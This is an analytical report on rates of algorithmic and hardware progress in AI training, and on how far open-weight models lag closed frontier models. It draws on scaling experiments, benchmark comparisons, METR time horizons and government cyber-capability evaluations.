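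Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure covers post-training as well as pretraining, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*. In a reply on the same page, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows exceptions, and suspects that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. The disclosure therefore doesn't show that a rival could build Anthropic's best system with less than 10²⁶ operations.

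It doesn't give a value for g either. According to a note that Willison (2025) carried in March 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and that later models would be much bigger. Most of the 2026 models also stayed below 10²⁶ operations and were far more capable, which fits rapid algorithmic progress. But both statements give only an upper limit on compute. Compute could have grown several times over below that limit, which would account for part of the improvement.

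The disclosure matters more because it suggests that the regressions may understate recent algorithmic progress. If an outside estimate of a model's compute is three times too high, the model's b in the Rosetta Stone equation falls by 0.168 × ln 3, or 0.18, about seven months of progress at the frontier. The trend would not change if researchers overestimated every model by the same factor, but it would be too low if their overestimates have grown as companies have become more secretive, which seems plausible.

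A government that makes an error of this size, believing a capability takes three times as much compute as it does, will overestimate a rival's wait by about nine months if g is 3. The hedger can avoid this mistake about itself because it knows how much compute its own training run used, but it lacks that knowledge when it judges how efficient its rivals are.

backslashN worries that the disclosure undermines international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov's answer is that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods new in 2026 are worth a factor of about three, so that an equivalent model would now take 10²⁶. These are guesses about one company's unpublished figures, but they illustrate how a fixed capability can drop to a given threshold while the newest models remain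 above it.

### The contribution of cheaper chips

Hardware improves more slowly than algorithms, and estimates of its rate of improvement disagree much less. At yearly growth factors of 1.3 to 1.4, the computation a dollar buys doubles every 25 to 32 months. With the value of 1.36 from Fogelson and colleagues, a dollar buys 2.5 times as much computation after three years. Over the same period, sixfold algorithmic progress each year would reduce the computation needed for training by a factor of 216.

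Price-performance grows more slowly than chip speed. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, performs up to 125 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format, and the H100, from 2022, performs up to 989 trillion. Speed grew about 1.5-fold a year, but the H100 also costs more.

The number format complicates the comparison. Older chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and according to Nesov the ratio is 4.4 on Nvidia's Rubin chips. A developer that learns to train with 8-bit numbers therefore gets more operations from the same hardware at the same price. An analyst has to count this gain under either h or g, but not both.

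### Whether followers know the methods

A regression on released models measures how efficiently their developers trained them, but it can't establish who else could have done the same. If a leading company discovers a method that halves the compute it needs and keeps the method secret, b rises for that company's models and the fitted trend gets steeper, but a rival still needs as much compute as before. Using the trend as g in the waiting-time formula therefore assumes that followers learn the methods, or find equally good ones, as fast as leaders adopt them.

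Companies do try to prevent this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." This shows that Anthropic believes its methods would help competitors, but not how long the methods stay secret or whether competitors have already found them independently.

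A trend drawn only from models with published recipes would be a better guide to what a follower can use. Patel and Han's comparison uses only such models, but their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, and they tested the models on relatively easy questions. The threefold estimate in *Price of Progress* covers open models at a more realistic scale, but it measures the cost of running them. Also, a company can release a model's weights without explaining how it trained the model.

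The data can also make followers look slower than they are, because these datasets omit companies' unreleased work and any state laboratory that never releases a model, however efficient its methods. They also omit a hedger's reserve, and would omit a rival's reserve too.

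## Controlled experiments on training efficiency

An ablation can identify which methods make training more efficient and test whether they would benefit a developer with little compute, at least on a small scale. A regression can estimate how fast efficiency improves, but it can't do either of these things. In an ablation, a researcher trains a model with some innovation, trains an otherwise identical model without it, and compares the compute each needs to reach the same loss. If the model without the innovation needs twice as much, the innovation has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. The researcher knows exactly how much compute each model used, so there is no need to estimate a company's compute budget. Hardly anyone can afford to train a frontier model twice, so these experiments use very small models.

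### Gains on a small model

The 2024 regression by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for that gain one innovation at a time. They used a transformer (the design behind today's language models) with only 3.6 million parameters.

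| Innovation | What it changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer's main step instead of after it | How the network keeps its internal values in a stable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | How training adjusts the weights | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | How the model keeps track of word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | The function that each layer applies to its inputs | 1.17 |
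| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | The formula for normalising | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | How the size of each adjustment changes during training | Under 1.05 |

Gains this small would have to multiply to have a large combined effect, and they mostly don't. If the gains from changing the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and schedule multiplied, reversing all four changes would raise the compute needed 3.55-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, the older recipe needed only 1.33 times as much compute. They compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each part contributed.

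They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older design that processes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The transformer relates all the tokens to one another at once. Moving from the LSTM to the modern transformer cut the compute needed by 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for better datasets, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and "mixture of experts" (a design that uses only part of the network for each token) brings the total to about 76-fold. The regression implies a gain 290 times larger.

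### Why one innovation can be worth more at scale

To explain the shortfall, Gundlach and colleagues trained each design at a range of sizes and fitted a scaling law to the results:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

As before, L is the loss and C is training compute. A larger exponent α means the loss falls faster towards its floor, which is 1.9 here. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for an early transformer and 0.093 for a modern one.

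Suppose an early transformer uses compute C, and an LSTM needs G times as much to reach the same loss. Then

A_T × C^(−0.089) = A_L × (G × C)^(−0.067)

where A_T and A_L are the constants for the two designs. Solving for G gives

G = constant × C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) = constant × C^0.33

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore roughly doubles the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, even if the transformer itself doesn't improve. At 10¹⁵ operations, the LSTM needs about six times as much compute as the transformer. At 1.3 × 10²², the budget that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, it would need about 1,300 times as much.

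Part of the 1,300-fold gain comes from a correction to how developers used the transformer. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that developers should enlarge the model and its training text in equal proportion. The formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* implies that this correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations but 3.7 at the 2023 budget. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for the other factor of 352. All the remaining innovations multiply the gain by 2.6, for a total of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the switch makes up 72% of the total and the correction 16%.

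The total is much less certain than the shares. The largest experimental runs used around 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figure extrapolates across five orders of magnitude to an LSTM that nobody has trained. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% up or down gives totals ranging from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, although the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the total in every case. Researchers have also spent far longer tuning transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The conclusion that later refinements to the transformer don't depend on scale is also slightly oversimplified. If the difference between 0.089 and 0.093 is real, it would compound to a factor of about two over seven orders of magnitude.

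### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had earlier proposed a similar distinction in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. Compute-independent advances give a similar gain at every scale, while compute-dependent advances give large gains with more compute but do little at small scale, or even make training worse. From published results, they estimated gains of 20- to 50-fold for the transformer and 7- to 11-fold for mixture of experts, and classified both as compute-dependent.

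They tested some of the smaller advances on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-2. In the results below, a figure under 1 means the method increased the compute needed.

| Method | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
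| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues classify the first three methods as compute-independent and the last two as compute-dependent. The results fit those labels only loosely. The combined gain from the "independent" methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, and the "dependent" ones improved only enough to stop doing harm. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. Counting operations can also miss reductions in training time. FlashAttention rearranges the same calculations to suit the chip's memory, so it saved almost no operations but cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

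Sanderson and colleagues' real-world example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained in 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800s. Meta used 30.84 million GPU hours on more powerful H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse. The elevenfold difference is a rough guide to efficiency, since the companies used different chips and data, and some observers doubt DeepSeek's figure. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that chip export controls can slow a country's progress but can't stop it.

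DeepSeek was not a small developer, though. Its training run used the equivalent of about 2,000 chips for two months. Josephson, who worked on the study, notes that DeepSeek's most helpful innovations were compute-dependent. The case is therefore good evidence about a rival with a tenth of a leader's compute, but weak evidence about one with a ten-thousandth.

### The cost of retraining GPT-2

Hobbyists can now afford to train a model that matches GPT-2. OpenAI trained the largest version in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, for about $43,000. On 31 January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported training a model for $73 that beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests (via Willison, 2026). By 4 March, the documentation of his *nanochat* project listed a training time of 2.02 hours on eight H100s, which cost $48. RepoPilot, a site that summarises code repositories, lists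 a record of 1.65 hours dated ten days later, which would cost about $40.

The fall from $43,000 to $48 is about 900-fold, or 2.6-fold a year, but part of it comes from cheaper chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a rough breakdown of the fall to $73: sixfold from hardware, fivefold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and eightfold from data. If these guesses are about right, learning algorithms and data together improved efficiency by only 1.7-fold a year.

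In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, participants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set loss as fast as they can, using fixed chips and data. According to METR (2026), they cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, a 31-fold speedup. Techniques taken directly from existing papers and software contributed a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing work 3.0-fold, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6-fold. A small team can evidently train models much more efficiently by applying what others have published.

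The contest began with fairly basic code, so its yearly rate overstates how fast the field was moving. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) treated the contest's gain as a proxy for all progress since 2019 and estimated about 1.6-fold a year. How much of the gain would hold at larger scale is also unclear. Keller Jordan, the contest's founder, has warned that some of the tricks probably won't work there. At least one does, since the Muon optimiser, invented for the contest, was later used in the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

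### The conflict with the regressions

Most of these rates are far below those from the regressions. The last column of the table uses the earlier worked example, in which a rival has a hundredth of the compute it needs, a flat budget, and chips that improve 1.4-fold a year.

| Evidence | Yearly gain | Rival's wait |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, models and data at 10¹⁹ operations | 1.57-fold | 5.8 years |
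| Gundlach and colleagues, compute fixed at 10¹⁸ | 1.58-fold | 5.8 years |
| Gundlach, NanoGPT speedrun | 1.6-fold | 5.7 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, compute growing to 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold | 4.3 years |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, regression on the most capable models | 6-fold | 2.2 years |

Patel and Han measured the 1.57-fold rate by changing the model recipe and the data together. Multiplying the gains from changing each one separately gives 1.9-fold, so the combined improvement was again smaller than the separate gains would suggest.

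Growing budgets explain some of the conflict. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* imagines developers who switch to transformers in 2018 and then only scale them up until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold over those years, an analyst using the regression method would record tenfold algorithmic progress, even though the algorithm never changed. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't improve when measured against ordinary transformers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a handful of changes like the switch to transformers.

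This matters for a hedger because better methods and datasets reduce the compute needed to reproduce its reserve, but buying more chips doesn't. A rival also already uses transformers, so it can't repeat the gain from abandoning LSTMs. If scale explains much of the regression rate, that rate overstates how quickly the head start shrinks.

However, scale can't explain all of the high rates. The direct matches by Ho, Denain and colleagues gave a median of tenfold a year, and those by Scher gave sixteenfold, even though the later models used less compute than the earlier ones.

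The more likely explanation is that the experiments leave out much of what makes recent models capable. They cover pretraining, mostly with published methods, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* stops at 2023. That paper cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models cost more to run. The experiments also exclude distillation and companies' private data. Their estimates may be too low even for pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture of experts with a constant twofold gain, while Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one estimate of sevenfold at 10²² operations and another of 20-fold at 10²⁰, with the gain rising with compute in both.

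The regressions on task scores therefore still give the better estimate of the overall rate of algorithmic progress in autonomous AI, while the experiments are more useful for judging which rivals benefit from that progress.

### Rivals with small budgets

Suppose someone publishes a method whose efficiency gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, roughly as the transformer's did. A rival with a hundredth of the hedger's compute can use it to train the reserved capability only if the gain is 100-fold at the rival's scale. The gain would then be 400-fold at the hedger's scale, and an analyst who measured it there would think the rival could close a much larger gap than it can.

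The absolute size of the rival's budget also matters. If the reserve took 10²⁶ operations to train, a rival with a hundredth of that compute has 10²⁴ operations, far more than any of these experiments used and enough to benefit from most known compute-dependent methods. The slow rates in the table therefore apply more to start-ups and university groups than to a state laboratory. A hedger facing both kinds of rival should expect its head start over the small groups to last considerably longer, as long as those groups have to train their own models.

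Secrecy probably protects less against better-funded rivals. Forethought argues that scale-dependent methods become easier to discover as compute grows, because the gain becomes too large to miss. With today's compute budgets, even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM. A developer with little compute might try the same idea, see no benefit and drop it.

Releasing weights removes the small rival's disadvantage in pretraining. A developer that trains at 10²⁵ operations gets the full benefit of every compute-dependent method it uses, and so does anyone who downloads the resulting model, whatever their budget. Post-training may depend on scale in a similar way. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning works poorly on small models, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reward its successes, though the evidence for this is only suggestive.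 If Forethought is right, a small rival might be unable to turn its own base model into a competent agent, but it could start from a large released model that already succeeds often enough to learn. The rival would still have to pay for the reinforcement learning, as Cursor did.

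## Measured lags between closed and open-weight models

A rival that can't afford to train a competitive base model has to wait until somebody publishes one. That wait is easier to measure than g, because test scores and release dates are public and nobody has to guess how much compute a company used.

The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from the day an open-weight model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. The scores come from the Progress Index, on which the testing firm Artificial Analysis rates models from different years on one scale.

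Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. On 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a developer publishes a better open-weight model, so it is shortest at release. If a new best open-weight model came out every 60 days and each one started 64 days behind, the lag would range from 64 to 124 days and average 94.

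Kimi K3, the previous version, started 95 days behind, and DeepSeek-R1 130 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. Ergo's lag matters little to a hedger unless the hedger's rivals refuse to use Chinese models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another of the firm's indices and found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind in June.

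These figures are all backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes them from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach today's best closed model. A hedger needs the forward-looking figure, because its reserve is a system that exists today, but that figure is a forecast. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and we can't tell from K3.1 Pro's lag when an open-weight model will reach that score.

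Predictions that extend past lags into the future can be badly wrong. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a line to shrinking lags and, apparently half-jokingly, extended it to zero. On the predicted date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, though on a different index.

### Averages on a combined index

Cottier's 2024 report for Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed models by 5 to 22 months, according to a later Epoch AI text that the Longterm Wiki copied. The range is wide because the lag differed by benchmark.

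Epoch AI now measures the lag with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, much as the Rosetta Stone scale does. In October 2025, it reported an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For January to May 2026, it reported an average of four months. The higher average is only weak evidence that the lag has grown, because four months is well inside the earlier interval.

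Both figures are low partly because Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the difference in scores isn't statistically significant. In the October analysis, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, so the gap was zero until OpenAI released o1-mini. Raschka puts the same Llama model 71 days behind at its release.

For the May analysis, Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and recalculated the index. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. Under this rule, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, could count as equal to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153.5 five months earlier. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the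 average lag rose from four months to six.

Six months also fits the size of the gap better. Open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 ECI points, and the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes about seven months. A rival also needs a model that really is as good as the reserve, so the stricter test is probably the better guide for a hedger.

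### Public and private tests

Developers can also train their models to do well on particular tests. Anyone can download the questions in a public benchmark, so they may end up in training data, and a developer can adjust its methods until its score rises. The owner of a private benchmark keeps the questions secret.

A 2026 comparison across nine public and eight private benchmarks found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones. It used about 110 intervals, each running from when a closed model first passed a given score on a benchmark to when an open-weight model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them in January 2025, an interval of 4.3 months, which matches Raschka's 130 days. In both groups of benchmarks, the lag was shortest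 around the release of R1 and has grown since.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its four-month estimate may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists longer lags on its more specialised tests, about seven months for reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly and six to seven months for hacking.

Training to the test may not explain the whole difference between public and private benchmarks. Owners of private benchmarks often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise to keep no data, and a faulty set-up at the host can lower a model's score. OpenAI had some access to FrontierMath, a private set of mathematics problems, and this may have helped its models pass thresholds early. The private benchmarks also test different skills from the public ones, and include every benchmark that the comparison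 classed as reasoning.

Those problems would make the lag on private benchmarks look too long. But developers also train their models on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, even when they can't see the questions, so the lag on ordinary work could be longer still.

| Measure | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, near-ties count as caught up | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 |
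| Epoch AI, near-ties count as caught up | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI, open-weight model must score higher | January to May 2026 | 6 |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 |
| Raschka, best open-weight model | 3 December 2026 | 3.1 |

The lag also depends on the kind of work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol. But DeepSeek V4-Pro scored only 41% on a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, against 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An agent that works for many hours builds up a long record of what it has done, so this weakness could matter more for autonomy than near-parity on shorter jobs. The newsletter Interconnects predicts that open-weight models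 will stay closest in coding, where developers have plenty of public data and can check answers automatically.

### Lags in task length

Many of these benchmarks consist of short questions, so they are a poor guide to autonomous work. METR's time horizon is more relevant. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each model on more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve relating success to the time a human expert needs, and reads the horizon off that curve.

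Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open-weight models trail by about 4.4 months. This lag also implies a difference in task length. If the horizon of the best closed model starts at H₀ and doubles every D months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

An open-weight model with a lag of L months has the horizon that the best closed model had L months ago. The ratio between the two horizons is therefore

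H(t) / H(t − L) = 2^(L/D)

With a lag of 4.4 months and Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open-weight model can. When the best closed model succeeds at half of 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight model succeeds at half of tasks that take about seven hours.

Success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so the range of tasks that only closed models can handle has much less sharp boundaries than the 8 to 12 hours Mozilla describes. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 12-hour figure, for Claude Opus 4.6, is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

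The 4.4-month lag is uncertain because METR has tested few open-weight models. When METR updated its list in May 2026, the newest open-weight model on it was Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. Its time horizon was about an hour, roughly the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier.

Mozilla's trends also conflict with a steady lag, because they imply that the horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. An eight-month lag in autonomy is at least as plausible as a lag of 4.4 months.

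### When progress speeds up

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of around seven months between 2019 and 2025. The table gives the ratio between closed and open-weight horizons at each rate.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
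|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 4.4 months | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 3.1 | 5.7 |

If progress speeds up and the lag stays the same, the gap in ability grows. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. A model 4.4 months behind would have a horizon of about 12 hours, and one nine months behind would have a horizon of less than five hours.

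Only L matters for a reserve that stays fixed. The ratio matters to a hedger that keeps improving its reserve, because it measures how much longer a task the newest version can handle.

But L may not stay constant. Suppose open-weight models are 4.4 months behind and still double their horizon every 5.5 months, while closed models now double theirs every 3.6 months. The gap is 4.4/3.6, or 1.22 doublings, which open-weight models need 6.7 months to cover. The backward-looking lag is only 4.4 months, so a hedger that relied on it would underestimate its head start.

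Some evidence suggests that the leaders are speeding up for reasons that followers can't fully copy. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI that does AI research. Followers can use public models for their own research, but not a leader's unreleased ones.

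Task length is an imperfect unit for these comparisons because the same ratio can represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Estimates of the doubling time seem fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affected every model equally would cancel out of the ratio between two models' horizons, so that ratio is more trustworthy than either horizon alone.

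### How followers keep up

Developers of open-weight models usually have much less compute than the leaders. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The waiting-time formula gives a lag of 13 months for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, assuming sixfold algorithmic progress a year, 1.4-fold hardware progress a year and a flat budget. Most measured lags are shorter.

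Distillation probably explains part of the difference. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it cuts the compute needed several-fold, citing Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so it contributed at most a sixfold reduction in tokens.

Distilling a model can take little text. Around 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from its interactions with Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models.

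If distillation cuts the required compute to a third, the follower's wait in the same example falls from 13 months to seven. Seven months is close to several of the measured lags, but that doesn't prove distillation is the cause, because a follower that tripled its budget every year would wait under nine months without it.

Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Models that reason well across many kinds of tasks usually need large-scale reinforcement learning, so a trailing developer still has to build training environments and pay for the runs.

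Observers disagree about how much distillation contributed to the strongest Chinese models. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that it played at most a relatively small part in Kimi K3, and credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and training environments. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* argues that distillation shortens the expensive final stage of turning a strong base model into a nearly leading one. Both could be right, since a method can contribute little to a model's total ability and still shorten that stage by several months. Nobody has published a measurement of how much distillation contributed to a leading open-weight model.

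Followers also copy research. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

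Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model that uses it. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy what works. Leaders can also learn from followers, especially when followers publish their models.

Hiring also spreads methods, though it probably favours the leaders. Researchers move from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but leading companies also recruit from smaller ones and from universities. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI has not quantified how much either copying or hiring contributes, but considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how followers keep up.

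### Models that run on consumer hardware

The best open-weight models need a server with several expensive chips, so individuals with ordinary computers have to wait for smaller models. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months before. The lag for models that fit on the card was seven months.

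That estimate came from question-answering tests, a combined index and users' votes, so it doesn't show that a gaming card could run an autonomous agent as capable as the best ones of seven months earlier. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for specific benchmarks. Mozilla's figures for September 2026 put the best model that fits on a single server ten points below the leader on an Artificial Analysis index, and the best one for a single graphics processor 23 points below.

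Shrinking a model weakens some abilities much more than others. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 7 billion parameters, the score fell only from 97.3% to 92.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but from 71.5% to 49.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Measuring the lag on mathematics alone would make the small model look nearly equivalent to R1.

The same caution applies to Tunguz's *Gemma 4 vs GPT-4o*, which reports that a model small enough for a phone matched GPT-4o after 23 months on HumanEval, a public coding test. For autonomous AI, the lag for models that run on consumer hardware is probably longer than seven months, but a company or state with its own server doesn't have to wait for those models.

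### Late weights and unreleased models

Developers sometimes launch a model before they publish its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October (The Next Web, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026) and published the weights twelve days later. The lag is 52 days if measured to the launch and 64 if measured to the release of the weights. Twelve days make little difference to a developer that holds autonomous AI in reserve, but an open-weight developer can also promise weights and never deliver them. Mozilla's ranking for 1 September has a separate label for models whose promised weights hadn't yet appeared.

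Leading companies also have models they haven't released. Raschka and Epoch AI note that this can make the measured lag too short. Suppose a hedger finishes its reserve in January, another company releases an equally capable closed model in May, and an open-weight model matches both in September. The measured lag is four months, but the hedger had its system for eight months before anyone could download an equivalent, though it had a closed competitor for the last four.

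A developer of open-weight models may have unreleased models too, and could publish one at any time. The measured lag would then overstate how long the developer needs to reach a given capability.

All the measured lags are for capabilities that some company had already released in a closed model, which followers could study and distil. If only the hedger has a capability, followers have no model to learn from and will probably take longer. The usual lag applies once another company releases an equivalent closed model, even if the hedger never releases anything.

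## Tests of open-weight models on autonomous hacking

METR has measured task length for only a few open-weight models, but the UK and US governments have tested the strongest ones at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked AI models' hacking ability since 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs similar tests. Hacking is unusually easy to measure because software can check automatically whether a model has got into a system. The tasks range from short exercises to simulated networks that would take an expert days. CAISI tests closed models with their developers' outer safeguards switched off, so it can measure abilities that those safeguards would otherwise block.

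An agent attacking a network has to plan, keep track of what it has tried and recover from mistakes over many hours, as in most other autonomous work. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 did these things more consistently than Z.ai's GLM-5.2, though K3 had no verified solutions on the hardest set of problems.

Hacking is an imperfect stand-in for autonomy in general. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 but significantly worse on an unpublished software-engineering test. AISI also warns against inferring other capabilities from its hacking results. Hacking tests can show how long open-weight models took to acquire one demanding autonomous skill, but the lag could be quite different for a reserve built to do, for example, scientific research.

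### The UK study of July 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. The main evidence comes from 70 tasks that each test a specific skill. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 need roughly one to three years, 19 need three to ten, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

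At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which is five months older. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, uses the same results to place V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would make its lag five to eight months.

AISI used only 70 of its 96 narrow tasks so that it could compare the results with those of older models. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed model when AISI ran all 96 with 50 million tokens per task, which could have revealed differences that show up only on newer tasks or with a larger token budget.

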